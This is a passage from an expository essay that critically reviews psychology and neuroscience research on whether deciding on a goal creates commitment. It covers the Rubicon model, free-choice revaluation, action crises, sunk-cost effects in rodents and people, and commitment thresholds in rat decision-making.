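It is less clear whether this commitment has to come from crossing the Rubicon, because the meta-analysis compared people with more and less motivation, not people who had and had not decided. Its result fits the Rubicon model, in which volitional strength rises with motivation. It also fits expectancy-value theory, because people who want something more should make better use of any tool for getting it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give if-then plans to people who want something equally strongly, only some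 of whom have decided to pursue it, and compare how much the plans help.

Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak had undecided students plan a change in their lives. The students then felt closer to a decision, which suggests that planning can contribute to commitment as well as depend on it. In the 66 studies where planning left commitment almost unchanged, people generally had the goal already, so they had less left to decide. A bookkeeper who is unsure about becoming a nurse might lean more towards it after working out how to apply. If she had already decided, the plan would just lead her to apply sooner.

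### How an automatic action can still be one's own

If the bookkeeper goes to her desk when the table is cleared, before she has thought about it, one might ask in what sense she chose to study that evening. *More Than Planned* (Bieleke, 2018) describes planned responses as hard to control and as needing no further conscious intent. Cravings are much the same. A familiar street corner may trigger an opiate patient's urge to buy heroin as quickly as a planned cue prompts him to write his curriculum vitae.

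The two responses came about differently. The patient's craving developed through repetition, not as a means to a goal, and he was in hospital to get rid of it. He made the plan in a single deliberate act, to help him do something he had agreed to do. Gollwitzer and Bargh (2005) describe implementation intentions as a "temporary and strategic form" of unconscious goal pursuit, in contrast to a lasting form that grows out of long experience. The decision to study is still the bookkeeper's, but she made it on Sunday for the whole week instead of every evening. Similarly, someone who sets an alarm clock has chosen when to get up, even though she is asleep when it rings.

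This defence works only if she can also cancel the plan. Brandstätter and colleagues argue that people can, because a plan affects them only for as long as they hold it. Their evidence comes from the students who tracked a moving circle, all of whom prepared for the number 3 both by making a plan and by copying the number. Those who planned first and then switched to copying gained less from copying than those who copied first. If the plan had still been working, they should have gained more than the others.

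That evidence is weak. The researchers had not predicted the result, it was barely statistically significant, and they suggest it may instead have arisen because some students who copied first had made their own plans. The students were also giving up only one way of doing a task, not the task itself. A better test would have people form a plan, abandon the goal, and then meet the cue again while doing something else. If the bookkeeper had left the course in March and still found herself reaching for her anatomy notes after supper in April, the plan would have become a habit that no longer served any of her goals.

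A plan could make the bookkeeper less flexible even while she still holds the goal. She might keep studying after supper when a free morning would suit her better. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter recognised this risk in 1997, but thought planners might be *better* at noticing other opportunities because an automatic response leaves more of their attention free. The people who listened for "Laura" and "mouse" instead became worse at picking out the other words that counted. However, they were listening to a story read quickly aloud, while the bookkeeper has all week to notice a free morning.

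## Defending, doubting and abandoning a decision already made

Giving up a goal is a bigger step than cancelling a plan. If the bookkeeper leaves her course in March, she reverses the decision that was supposed to settle whether she would become a nurse. The Rubicon model allows for this, but implies that a decision should be harder to undo than a preference. This may be because people judge an option more favourably once they have chosen it.

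### Liking an option more after choosing it

Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Brehm introduced the *free-choice experiment*. It has three steps:

1. People rate a set of items, such as posters, music albums or jobs.
2. They choose between two items to which they gave similar ratings.
3. They rate all the items again.

The second time, people typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Researchers call this the *spreading of alternatives*:

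spread = change in rating of chosen item − change in rating of rejected item

If someone rates two posters 7 out of 10, then after choosing rates the chosen one 7.5 and the rejected one 6.5, the spread is the chosen poster's change minus the rejected one's, or 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The spread is usually smaller when one item was clearly better from the start. According to dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about turning down something they like, so they adjust their opinions to fit their choice. An easy choice causes little discomfort, so they adjust less.

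In the Rubicon model, commitment to a goal depends partly on how desirable the goal seems. If choosing a goal makes it seem more desirable, the choice strengthens commitment. The bookkeeper would then have more reason to stay with nursing simply because she had chosen it.

### A choice can reveal a preference without changing it

In 2010 Chen and Risen argued that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains the problem and demonstrates it with simulations.

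Suppose the bookkeeper is choosing a holiday, and her true liking is 7.3 for Lisbon and 6.7 for Rome. Ratings are imprecise, so on Monday she might give both cities a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably pick Lisbon, which she likes slightly more. If she rates them again on Friday, her ratings will on average be close to 7.3 and 6.7, a spread of 0.6. Her liking for Lisbon has not changed, but her choice revealed a preference that Monday's ratings did not show.

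Comparing difficult choices with easy ones does not solve the problem. When the choice is easy, the first ratings already show which item the person prefers, so her choice adds little information and produces little false spread. Izuma and Murayama ran 10,000 simulations of ten people rating 80 items, with preferences that never changed. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none, just as dissonance theory predicts.

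Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates everything twice and only then chooses. A choice cannot affect ratings that people have already given, so any spread in this group must have another cause, and researchers can subtract it from the spread in the usual order. Chen and Risen found a spread in the control group too, and in their first experiment the usual order produced no reliable effect beyond it. When they made the choice matter more to people, the usual order produced a larger spread, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .06).

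Sharot and colleagues instead stopped people's preferences from influencing the choice. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen showed nonsense strings of letters. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen later rose, but ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

This experiment also helps show whether choosing itself changes people's opinions. Someone torn between Lisbon and Rome may notice that Lisbon is near a beach, so her opinion changes while she is deciding, not because she has decided. Sharot's participants had no real options to compare when they chose, so this cannot explain their result. However, the result is not strong, as it was significant only on a one-tailed test.

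Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the problem properly and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though by about a third less than the earlier estimate of 0.61 suggested.

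These studies averaged only about 51 participants each, and some larger ones have found no effect. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk in which choosing did not change preferences. Klusowski and colleagues likewise found that people did not expect to enjoy a chocolate more because they had picked it. The results may differ because gambles and identical chocolates leave little room for reinterpretation, whereas a holiday has many features that people can come to see differently, and a career has even more. But this explanation came after the results, and researchers would have to test it by varying how many features the options have.

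### Why revaluation might help people act

The original dissonance theory did not explain why inconsistency bothers people. *An action-based model of cognitive-dissonance processes* proposes that many thoughts push people towards particular actions. When such thoughts conflict, it is hard to act, and the resulting discomfort prompts people to resolve the conflict. For example, if the bookkeeper still found the flat as tempting as before her decision, she might spend her evenings looking at property listings. Finding the flat less attractive would make it easier for her to study.

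This is close to Gollwitzer's reasoning about the implemental mindset, and it predicts that planning should increase revaluation. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2002), in *Testing the action-based model of cognitive dissonance*, had people make an easy or a difficult decision, then had some of them think about how to carry it out. Ratings of the chosen and rejected options moved furthest apart among people who had made a difficult decision and thought about carrying it out. A second experiment found similar results even when people wrote about carrying out a *different* decision, so the effect did not depend on finding new merits in the chosen option while planning how to use it.

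Both experiments predate Chen and Risen's objection. Izuma and Murayama list the paper among those the objection affects, but think that differences between randomly assigned groups may still hold, because the false spread should be about the same in each. They caution that without a proper control, nobody can say how much real revaluation took place in either group, and that a manipulation such as planning might change how noisy people's ratings are.

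Harmon-Jones, Price and Harmon-Jones (2015), in *Supine body posture decreases rationalizations*, tested the model by having people lie down, which they expected to reduce the motivation to act. People rationalised less when lying down. This fits the idea that revaluation serves action, though lying down may affect people in other ways, for instance by making them less alert.

If this account is right, a difficult decision leaves a conflict, and the planning that follows gives people a reason to resolve that conflict. The bookkeeper's opinion of nursing might then improve most on the evening she starts filling in the application form.

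### Making committed people weigh a goal again

The experiments on revaluation do not ask people to question their choices. Another way to study commitment is to make people weigh the pros and cons again. If deciding changes nothing, weighing them again should affect decided and undecided people in much the same way.

In *Mindset and Relationship Illusions* (2001), Gagné and Lydon asked people in romantic relationships either to weigh a goal or to plan how to reach it. Planning led people to idealise their partners more than weighing did when the goal had nothing to do with the relationship, but weighing led to more idealised views when the goal concerned the relationship. In a second study, only highly committed people defended their relationships in this way after weighing, though both they and less committed people saw their partners in a more flattering light after planning.

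This suggests that people defend a commitment more when they are more strongly committed. However, the researchers did not assign people to be committed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how good their relationships were. People were also weighing goals they had not yet decided on. Someone might have been wondering whether to move in with her boyfriend, for example, while taking for granted that she would stay with him. The people in the study therefore protected an existing bond when a related question threatened it, but nobody had to reconsider a decision already made.

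Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, asked people to reconsider. In the first of four studies, 58 students named either a goal they had decided to pursue or one they were undecided about, such as changing their main subject. They rated statements such as "I am strongly committed to pursuing this goal", listed the good and bad consequences of pursuing the goal and of not pursuing it, then rated the statements again. The second study repeated this with 118 students. The fourth gave 87 students either the goal of managing their time better, which most students in an earlier survey had already decided on, or the goal of becoming more creative, which most were undecided about.

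| Commitment | Decided: before → after weighing | Undecided: before → after weighing |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 7-point scale | 6.1 → 6.6 | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| Second study, 9-point scale | 7.6 → 7.9 | 7.1 → 6.8 |
| Fourth study, 7-point scale | up 0.10 | down 0.28 |

The same exercise strengthened commitment in people who had decided and weakened it in people who had not. In the second study, decided people also had clearer plans after the weighing exercise. The changes were small, but they went in opposite directions, which rules out some simple explanations. If extreme ratings had drifted back towards the average, the two groups would have moved closer together. If thinking about a goal made people's existing attitudes more extreme, the undecided group should also have become more committed, since it too started well above the middle of the scale.

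The reason seems to lie in how people weighed the pros and cons. In the second study, everyone had to list equal numbers of each and estimate how likely each one was. Decided people rated the pros 80% likely on average, compared with 64% among undecided people, but the two groups rated the cons almost the same (66% and 65%). Nenkov and Gollwitzer call this a defensive focus on the pros. But people had picked their own goals, and the decided ones may have made up their minds because the benefits were likely. If the bookkeeper expects to find work as a nurse because hospitals are short of staff, she may be right.

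The third study avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. The researchers told 87 adults that there were two tests of concentration, though both consisted of the same 20 very difficult anagrams. Some people chose a test, while others were to try each one before choosing. All wrote down the pros and cons that had come to mind, then worked on the anagrams for as long as they liked.

People who had chosen listed an average of 1.03 pros and 0.61 cons, compared with 0.40 pros and 1.14 cons for those who had not. They also worked on the anagrams for about 15 minutes, compared with 5. These figures support a bias after the decision, but they do not fit the idea that undecided people are impartial, because the undecided group listed nearly three times as many cons as pros and was more one-sided than the group that had chosen.

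A simpler possible explanation for the difference in persistence is that the undecided people expected to try a second test and saved their time and energy for it. Nenkov and Gollwitzer reply that people usually mobilise more effort when they expect further challenges, but people can also pace themselves. Everyone in this study also weighed pros and cons, so the longer persistence could come from having chosen rather than from weighing after the choice.

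Nenkov and Gollwitzer found that the difference also depended on self-defensiveness, a general tendency to avoid unpleasant truths about oneself. Among highly defensive people, those who had chosen persisted much longer than those who had not, but among the least defensive there was no reliable difference. The effect of a decision therefore varied with defensiveness in this study and with commitment in Gagné and Lydon's, so neither study shows that everyone becomes biased after making a decision.

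The fourth study measured behaviour outside the experiment. A day after the weighing exercise, students received a link to a website about their goal. Of those with the time-management goal, 28% (13 students) visited it, compared with 9% (4 students) of those with the creativity goal. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the numbers are small, and busy students may have more use for time-management tips whether or not they have decided anything.

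### Why the opposite effects matter

Despite these problems, the opposite effects of weighing are among the best evidence that a decision changes something. Most mindset experiments compare people who weigh with people who plan, so the exercise itself might produce the difference. Here both groups did the same exercise. If deciding were just the point at which one option overtakes another, reviewing the pros and cons should tend to move everyone's commitment in the same direction, or according to what the review turned up, regardless of whether they regarded the question as settled.

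The decided students may still have defended their goals because they liked them more, since strong preferences might bias people's thinking even without a decision. Football supporters find excuses for their team, though few of them ever resolved to support it. The decided students were more committed from the start, but only by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, which seems a small gap to explain a change of direction.

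It is also unclear whether this defence is anything more than dissonance reduction. Nenkov and Gollwitzer argue that it is more, because people feel dissonance only about actions they chose freely, and the experimenters had told the students to do the weighing. This argument is not very strong, because the students had still chosen their goals freely, and dissonance theory predicts discomfort when people dwell on the drawbacks of something they chose freely. On the action-based model, both explanations can be right, because reducing dissonance would be how people protect a decision they have to act on.

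### Wishing to do something else

Committed people can defend a goal when someone makes them question it and still be distracted by what they gave up. Psychologists call this distraction *motivational interference*, and Gorges and Grund described the harm it can do. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* (Stojanovic, Grund and Fries, 2020) cites earlier research in which students reported on what they were doing during the day. These students wanted to do something else 63.1% of the time they were studying.

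Stojanovic and colleagues think this "waters down" the model's strict separation between considering other activities and pursuing a chosen one. They write, "There *is* a bridge leading back to all the possibilities". Their evidence counts against any claim that people who have decided are entirely focused on their goal, but much less against commitment itself. The bookkeeper may wish she were at the cinema while she studies anatomy without questioning her decision to be a nurse or leaving her desk.

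Habits may reduce the distraction. Stojanovic and colleagues had 91 students each choose a new study habit and record it on a phone app for six weeks, producing 2,574 reports. As studying became more automatic, students less often wanted to do other things and felt less interference. The researchers interpret this as an effect of the habit, but they did not assign students to have stronger or weaker habits, so studying may also have felt more automatic on days when there was nothing better to do.

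### Action crises

Sometimes the doubt concerns the goal itself. Brandstätter, Herrmann and Schüler (2013), in *The Struggle of Giving Up Personal Goals*, define an *action crisis* as a conflict, arising as setbacks accumulate, between continuing to pursue a goal and giving it up. The bookkeeper is in an action crisis if she fails three exams, falls out with her supervisor and begins to ask herself every Sunday whether to go on. A single failed exam would not normally be enough.

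Researchers mostly measure these crises by giving the same people a questionnaire about a personal goal several times, to see whether a crisis at one point predicts what happens later. This method depends on people recognising and reporting their own doubts. Researchers also cannot ethically put someone through months of failure to study the effects.

In an action crisis, people return to the questions they asked before they decided. Brandstätter and Schüler (2013) therefore analyse it in terms of costs and benefits in *Action crisis and cost-benefit thinking*. In the Rubicon model's terms, a motivational question has reappeared during a volitional phase, and Brandstätter's group call the crisis "a motivational phase in goal striving" in the title of a 2015 article. Gollwitzer expected no renewed weighing before people start to act. Action crises usually come later, so they do not directly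 contradict him, but they do mean that the order of the phases is not fixed.

In two longitudinal studies totaling 364 participants, Ghassemi, Bernecker and colleagues (2017) found that an action crisis over completing a university degree predicted a decline in how desirable and attainable people considered the degree. After a free choice, by contrast, people come to value the chosen option more. Seeing the degree as less desirable may make giving up easier, since the student loses less by leaving.

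The order of events suggests that the crisis lowers the goal's value, but does not prove it. Poor marks could make a student both doubt her degree and think less of it, and thinking less of it may also make her doubt it more. Ghassemi and colleagues proposed that doubts and evaluations influence each other over time.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Nenkov and Gollwitzer's suggestion that negative feedback might prompt committed people to weigh the pros and cons again, which would probably strengthen their commitment. Ghassemi and colleagues found that doubts led to devaluation instead. A likely explanation is that Nenkov and Gollwitzer's participants had suffered no particular setback. They had to think of drawbacks themselves, and an imagined drawback is easier to play down than three failed exams. One could test this by asking some people in an action crisis to do the weighing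 exercise and comparing them with others in a crisis who do not. If the exercise still strengthened their commitment, the defence would be more robust than the findings on action crises suggest.

Brandstätter and Herrmann (2016), in *Goal Disengagement in Emerging Adulthood*, write that even highly committed people may come to doubt a goal after recurring setbacks. They see an "adaptive potential" in such crises, whereas Marion-Jetten, Schattke and Taylor, in *Coping With the Crisis*, describe action crises as harmful to both goal achievement and psychological health. Both views can be right. If the bookkeeper is going to pass in the end, months of doubt will only hurt her, but if she has no realistic chance, the same doubts may keep her from wasting two years.

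Marion-Jetten and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm. They had 121 people either do a 15-minute mindfulness exercise or read magazines, and then measured how they dealt emotionally with an imagined crisis over their most important goal. The exercise helped them cope, but because the crisis was imaginary, the result is weak evidence about whether calmer people would continue or give up.

Brandstätter and colleagues agree with Klinger that giving up a goal is a process rather than a single event. In the Rubicon model, however, commitment begins with a decision. The bookkeeper could therefore commit to a goal in one evening but take a year to give it up.

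### What "irrevocable" can mean

Achtziger and Gollwitzer call Caesar's commitment irrevocable, but describe only a "firm" sense of commitment in ordinary people who turn a wish into a goal. The evidence supports the weaker word, since people do abandon goals after deciding on them.

A decision can still be hard to revoke if undoing it takes more than preventing it would have. In the invented example, nursing scored 40 and the office job 30 when the bookkeeper decided. Suppose she then hears that nurses work more night shifts than she thought, which lowers nursing's score by 12 points. Before the decision, this would have brought nursing down to 28, and she would have kept her office job. But if choosing nursing had already raised its score to 45, the same news would leave it at 33, and she would stick with nursing.

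This gives "irrevocable" a measurable meaning. Researchers could give people the same bad news just before or just after they decide, and compare how many go ahead. The difference should be greatest for news that is easy to explain away, and should shrink as real setbacks accumulate. The test would have to take place before people had invested any time or money in the goal.

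## Whether commitment comes at a moment or by degrees

Comparing people just before and just after a decision can show that deciding made a difference. To find out whether commitment arrives all at once or builds up, researchers would have to give people the same bad news at several times. Suppose many bookkeepers are thinking of becoming nurses, and each hears at some point that nurses work more night shifts than she thought. The invented figures below show how many would give up the idea under two hypotheses.

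| When she hears the news | Commitment is a threshold | Commitment is a growing bias |
|---|---|---|
| The day before she decides | 40% | 40% |
| The day after she decides | 0% | 38% |
| After a year of training | 0% | 25% |
| After two years of training | 0% | 10% |

If commitment is a threshold, new evidence stops counting once a student has decided to train as a nurse, whereas if it is a growing bias, evidence always counts but she needs more and more of it to change her mind. People do leave nursing courses, so the strict version of the threshold can't be right for goals like hers. A milder version would give new evidence a small, constant weight after the decision instead of none, and would still predict a sharp drop in that weight on the day she decides.

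The lower rows of the table would be hard to interpret in real life. After two years, the bookkeeper needs only one more year of training to earn a nurse's salary, so she has better reasons to stay than she did at the start, even if she isn't biased. Researchers therefore have to keep the remaining work and reward the same, or calculate what an unbiased person would do and see whether people persist longer than that. Both methods are easier with choices that take seconds or minutes, and much of the evidence comes from rats and mice.

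### A rat that stops listening

The threshold has an exact form in the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of how people and animals make quick choices. Suppose a rat hears clicks from its left and right and has to work out which side produces more. In the model, the rat keeps a running total that goes up by one for each click on the right and down by one for each click on the left, with some random error. The total has a limit in each direction, called a *bound*. When it reaches a bound, the rat has decided, and later clicks no longer change the total.

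For example, with bounds at +8 and −8 and no random error, a rat that hears 12 clicks on the right and 4 on the left has reached +8 and will turn right. It has stopped counting, so it still turns right even if the next ten clicks all come from the left, which would have taken a rat that was still counting to −2 and made it turn left.

This stopping rule differs from the Rubicon model's facit tendency, which depends on how much a person has found out, not on how far one option is ahead.

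In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment of decision in the brains of 12 rats. Each rat held its nose in a central port while two speakers played random clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. The speakers together averaged 40 clicks a second, split 39 to 1 on the easiest trials and 26 to 14 on the hardest. When the sound stopped, the rat could turn to one side, and it got water if it chose the side with more clicks. Because it had to keep still until then, it could decide without showing it.

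Meanwhile, probes recorded about 300 neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to work out how the overall pattern of activity changed from moment to moment, using only the firing of the neurons and the timing of the clicks, without assuming at the start that there was a bound. The gaps between clicks let them separate changes caused by the clicks from changes that happened without any input.

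Early in a trial, the clicks caused most of the change in activity. Later, the activity kept changing on its own and the clicks hardly affected it. It also changed direction, and a different pattern replaced the one that had tracked the evidence. This is a little like pushing a ball across a flat hilltop until it reaches the edge and rolls down by itself.

Luo and colleagues then built a simpler model with a bound and used it to estimate when the switch happened on each trial. If the rat committed at the switch, only clicks before it should have influenced the rat's choice. They tested this on 9,397 trials in which the estimated switch came at least 0.2 seconds after the sound began and at least 0.2 seconds before it ended. The influence of the clicks fell abruptly to zero at the estimated switch.

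The switch could come a second or more before the rat started to move. It was also not the start of preparing to move, since rats often lean towards one side before they hear anything, because of earlier trials, and still go on to use the clicks.

This is strong evidence for a threshold in this task, although the test was not fully independent. The model that estimated the moment of commitment already contained a bound, and Luo and colleagues fitted it to the rats' choices as well as their neural activity. Even so, if the rats had kept listening after that moment, later clicks should still have helped to predict which way they turned.

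The other weakness is that the method detected a moment of commitment in only 34.7% of trials. On the remaining trials the rats made more mistakes and the evidence tended to be weaker, as one would expect if the sound often stopped before they reached a bound. The rats still had to turn one way or the other. If this explanation is right, an animal can choose without committing, and an observer can't infer from a choice alone that a threshold was crossed.

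### Changes of mind

Another study from the same laboratory seems to point the other way. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields across model-predicted changes of mind*, trained five rats on a version of the task in which the right answer could change. One speaker produced an average of 38 clicks a second and the other produced 2, but the speakers swapped roles at random about once a second. The sound lasted half a second to two seconds, and about two thirds of trials included at least one swap. To get water, the rat had to choose the side that was clicking faster at the end.

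The rats learned to give recent clicks more weight than old ones. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues used a model of the rats' choices to predict when each rat would start to favour the other side. They also recorded neurons in the frontal orienting fields, a region that helps rats prepare to turn. The neurons' activity tracked the side that the evidence favoured so far, and it reversed within 100 milliseconds when the model predicted a change of mind.

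This model has no bound, so evidence counts until the sound stops. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues left the bound out partly because an earlier study, in which the speakers never swapped, had found that the best-fitting bound was so high that the rats would in effect never reach it. But Luo's speakers didn't swap either, and Luo's rats did seem to reach a bound.

Different methods may explain the disagreement about the unchanging task. The earlier study used only the rats' choices, while Luo and colleagues estimated the moment of commitment from the neurons. When they lined up the trials by the start of the sound instead, the sharp drop disappeared. The rats committed at very different times across trials, so averaging turned many sudden drops into one smooth decline. A model based on choices alone could easily have missed those drops.

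The rats may also have adapted to the task. If the speakers never swap, the first half-second is a good guide to the rest, and a rat loses little by deciding early. If they swap every second, a rat that stops listening early will often be wrong. Whether a rat stops deliberating early may therefore depend on how likely the facts are to change. Researchers could test this by training the same rats on both tasks and using neural recordings to estimate when they commit in each.

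Boyd-Meredith and colleagues use "change of mind" narrowly, to mean a change in a rat's provisional choice. Their rats had not yet committed to anything, like the bookkeeper when she leans towards nursing on Monday and towards the flat on Tuesday. In other experiments they cite, people or animals started to reach for one target and then turned towards another, possibly because they were still processing what they had already seen. So people and animals can sometimes reverse a choice after they have begun to act on it.

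### Waiting for something already accepted

Researchers can study quitting more directly in tasks that let animals accept an offer and then leave. In one such task, Restaurant Row, mice or rats run around a loop with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour of food. At each site, the pitch of a tone signals how long the animal would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. In many versions, each site has two zones. While the animal stays in the *offer zone*, the countdown doesn't start, and the animal can skip the offer. If it enters the *wait zone*, it has accepted the offer and the countdown begins, but it can still quit at any point and get nothing. A session lasts a fixed time, so waiting at one site leaves less time for the others.

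The human version is called Web-Surf. People have 30 minutes to collect short videos of things like kittens and bicycle accidents, and a download bar replaces the tone.

These tasks let researchers measure the effect of *sunk costs*, which are time or effort that someone has spent and can't get back. Suppose one mouse accepts a 15-second wait and has waited 5 seconds, while another accepts a 25-second wait and has waited 15. Both have 10 seconds left before they get the same food. If only the future mattered, they would be equally likely to stay. Sweis and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice, rats and people were all more likely to stay if they had already waited longer.

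Time spent in the offer zone did not have this effect, although it also used up the limited session time. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021), in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, found the same contrast in people recruited online. They suggest that someone who accepts an offer may be crossing a "mental Rubicon", from deliberating into the more closed state that Gollwitzer described. Time already spent waiting would then add a bias that grows during the wait, so these experiments seem to show both a threshold and a gradual build-up.

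#### The objection from selection

Ott and colleagues (2022) argued that the build-up could appear even in animals that ignored the past. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) explain this argument in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* before replying to it. An animal's willingness to wait varies from one visit to the next. A mouse might usually wait up to 18 seconds for banana pellets, but only 16 on one visit and 27 on another, when it is hungrier. On the first of these visits, it would accept a 15-second offer but skip a 25-second one. On the hungrier visit, it would accept either.

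Visits that reach "10 seconds to go, 15 already spent" began with a 25-second offer, so on most of them the mouse was very keen, while visits that reach "10 seconds to go, 5 already spent" include many on which it was only fairly keen. We would therefore expect the mouse to stay more often after the longer wait even if the time already spent had no effect on its decision. Ott and colleagues built a simulation based on this reasoning, and their simulated animals showed the sunk-cost pattern.

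Redish and colleagues reran the simulation and confirmed the pattern, but rejected the explanation. When they made the simulated animals accept every offer, so that less keen animals entered the long waits too, the pattern was at least as strong. They also tried 36 combinations of how much willingness varied between visits and how much it wandered during a wait. Across these, the strength of selection by initial willingness had no linear relation to the size of the sunk-cost effect.

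Redish and colleagues traced the effect to two other features of the simulation. A simulated animal quits when its willingness falls below a limit, and this limit drops by one second for every second of waiting. Its willingness can also drift upwards with no maximum. When they kept the limit fixed and stopped willingness from rising, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the simulated animals were sensitive to sunk costs after all, because both features depend on the time spent waiting.

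This conclusion goes too far. In the simulation, the limit starts at the length of the offer and falls to zero when the food arrives, so it equals the time left to wait. An animal that stays while its present willingness exceeds the time left is behaving rationally, and it doesn't need to consider the time it has already spent. The pattern can still appear because animals whose willingness happens to fall during the wait leave, so those that remain after 15 seconds are more willing on average. This selection happens during the wait instead of at the entrance. Making the animals accept every offer doesn't remove it, since the unwilling ones leave a little later. The reply shows that Ott and colleagues identified the wrong stage of selection, but it doesn't show that the pattern requires a sunk-cost bias.

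A better argument against the simulation comes from comparing it with Redish and colleagues' data on 208 mice and 46 rats. The simulation could match how strongly the animals responded to time spent only by getting their response to time left badly wrong. That counts against this particular simulation, though another version with the same selection might fit better.

#### What the sunk-cost pattern has to do with commitment

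In most of the data, the time an animal had already waited mattered mainly on bad deals, where the remaining wait was longer than it would usually accept for that food, and made little difference once the remaining wait fell below that limit. Redish and colleagues think the animals were reconsidering a mistake. On their account, a mouse that has accepted too long a wait is torn between leaving and staying, and is more inclined to stay because leaving would waste the time already spent. This is plausible, but their rerun of Ott's simulation also produced a larger effect on bad deals, so the finding fits both explanations.

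Kazinka and colleagues found a clear sunk-cost effect in the original version of Web-Surf, but none in a version where people had to click a yellow button whenever it turned darker, every 7 to 10 seconds during the wait. The researchers had added the button only to check that people were paying attention. They had usable data from 259 people in the original version and 280 in the version with the button. People with the button also quit less often, after 1.3% of accepted offers on average, compared with 3.1% in the original.

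They suggest that the button kept people too busy to reconsider and may have made them more focused on carrying out what they had chosen. Yet these people, who behaved most like committed people because they rarely quit, showed no sunk-cost effect, so the effect can't be a simple measure of how committed someone is. It may instead arise when someone who has accepted an offer reconsiders it and counts the time already spent as a reason to stay. The selection argument can also explain the result, since there is less selection among those who stay when fewer people leave.

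The best evidence here for a moment of commitment comes from when the effect begins. In the original Web-Surf task, it appeared only after about five seconds of waiting. Kazinka and colleagues suggest that some people were still deciding when they clicked to accept and became committed a few seconds later. Redish and colleagues describe a similar result in rats that had no separate offer zone. The effect began after roughly five seconds if the rats could not predict the delay, but immediately if they already knew it and had apparently decided on the way to the site. Commitment would then depend on when the animal makes up its mind rather than when it crosses a line on the floor, which is also how the Rubicon model treats decisions.

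Persistence does not always grow, however. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021) gave ten mice a choice between two levers. One delivered a small amount of water for a fixed number of presses, either 6 or 12. The other delivered two or five times as much water, but each reward required one more press than the last. The mice were sensitive to sunk costs in most settings, but this sensitivity almost vanished when the large reward was only double the small one and the small one took six presses. Starting to work for a reward did not by itself make the mice unwilling to stop, and the quality of the alternative seems to have mattered.

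### Filling a net

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that commitment grows by degrees. Participants filled fishing nets on a screen. On each turn they saw how much crab, octopus and fish was on offer, chose one and added that amount to the net. They earned 25 pence for each full net and nothing for a partly filled one. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again.

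The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped. Suppose a net holds 40 and already contains 30 crabs, but crabs have dropped to 2 a turn while octopus has risen to 12. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crab takes five more turns, while emptying the net and filling it with octopus takes four, so switching is better even though the net is three-quarters full.

The offers in the experiment kept changing, so Holton and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a model that simulated many possible futures and selected the option that would fill the net soonest on average. The model accounts for the greater value of a fuller net, so the comparison separates a good reason to continue from a bias. The model predicted people's choices better than three simpler strategies did, but all 30 people in the study stuck with their current catch longer than the model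 would have. This extra reluctance to switch increased as the net filled.

People had two kinds of reason to switch. Another catch could become more plentiful, which Holton and colleagues call *temptation*, or the current one could become scarce, which they call *frustration*. Both had less influence as the net filled, but the influence of temptation fell faster. If the bookkeeper is like these people, late in her training she will barely notice an excellent job in accountancy but will still notice that nurses' pay has collapsed. This fits the mindset experiments in which people who had decided still noticed unwelcome information about their chosen course.

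A separate task suggests that attention is responsible. The three creatures appeared on the screen for half a second, and people then clicked on where each had been, knowing that this would not affect their catch. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting. Their accuracy for that creature increased the longer they had been collecting it, while their accuracy for the other two did not change. People with a larger advantage for the current creature also over-persisted more (a correlation of .50). This doesn't establish causation, since a person who cares more about finishing the net might both watch the crabs more closely and be less willing to drop them.

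#### When brain damage improves performance

A scanner measured activity across people's brains while they did the task. Between choices, activity tracked their progress most strongly in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, low in the middle of the front of the brain. People whose activity there tracked their progress more closely also over-persisted more. As the net filled, activity in the ventral striatum stopped reflecting the value of the alternatives but still reflected the value of the current catch. The anterior cingulate cortex, which other research links to giving up one course of action for another, showed no reliable loss of information about the alternatives. The alternatives therefore seem to lose their influence even though some brain regions still carry information about them.

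To test whether the ventromedial area helps cause over-persistence, Holton and colleagues recruited 26 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and analysed 23 of them. The four with damage at the spot identified in the earlier scans over-persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. The researchers also searched across all the patients' brains without using those scans, and identified almost the same spot and five patients, including the same four.

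These five patients filled their nets in about 0.8 fewer turns than the other patients and about as quickly as healthy people. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they hadn't simply forgotten what they were collecting. They seem to have been better at abandoning a net that was no longer worth filling. Over-commitment was a handicap in this task, but Holton and colleagues note that it may help elsewhere, because people who keep re-examining their goals waste effort and get distracted.

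Four or five patients are very few, and the study was not preregistered. The brain area found in the patient search was barely larger than chance could explain (269 units of volume, against a minimum of 255). The scans pointed to the same area, which supports the finding. But the patient comparison measured how much patients over-persisted in general, so it is weaker evidence about why the bias *grows* with progress.

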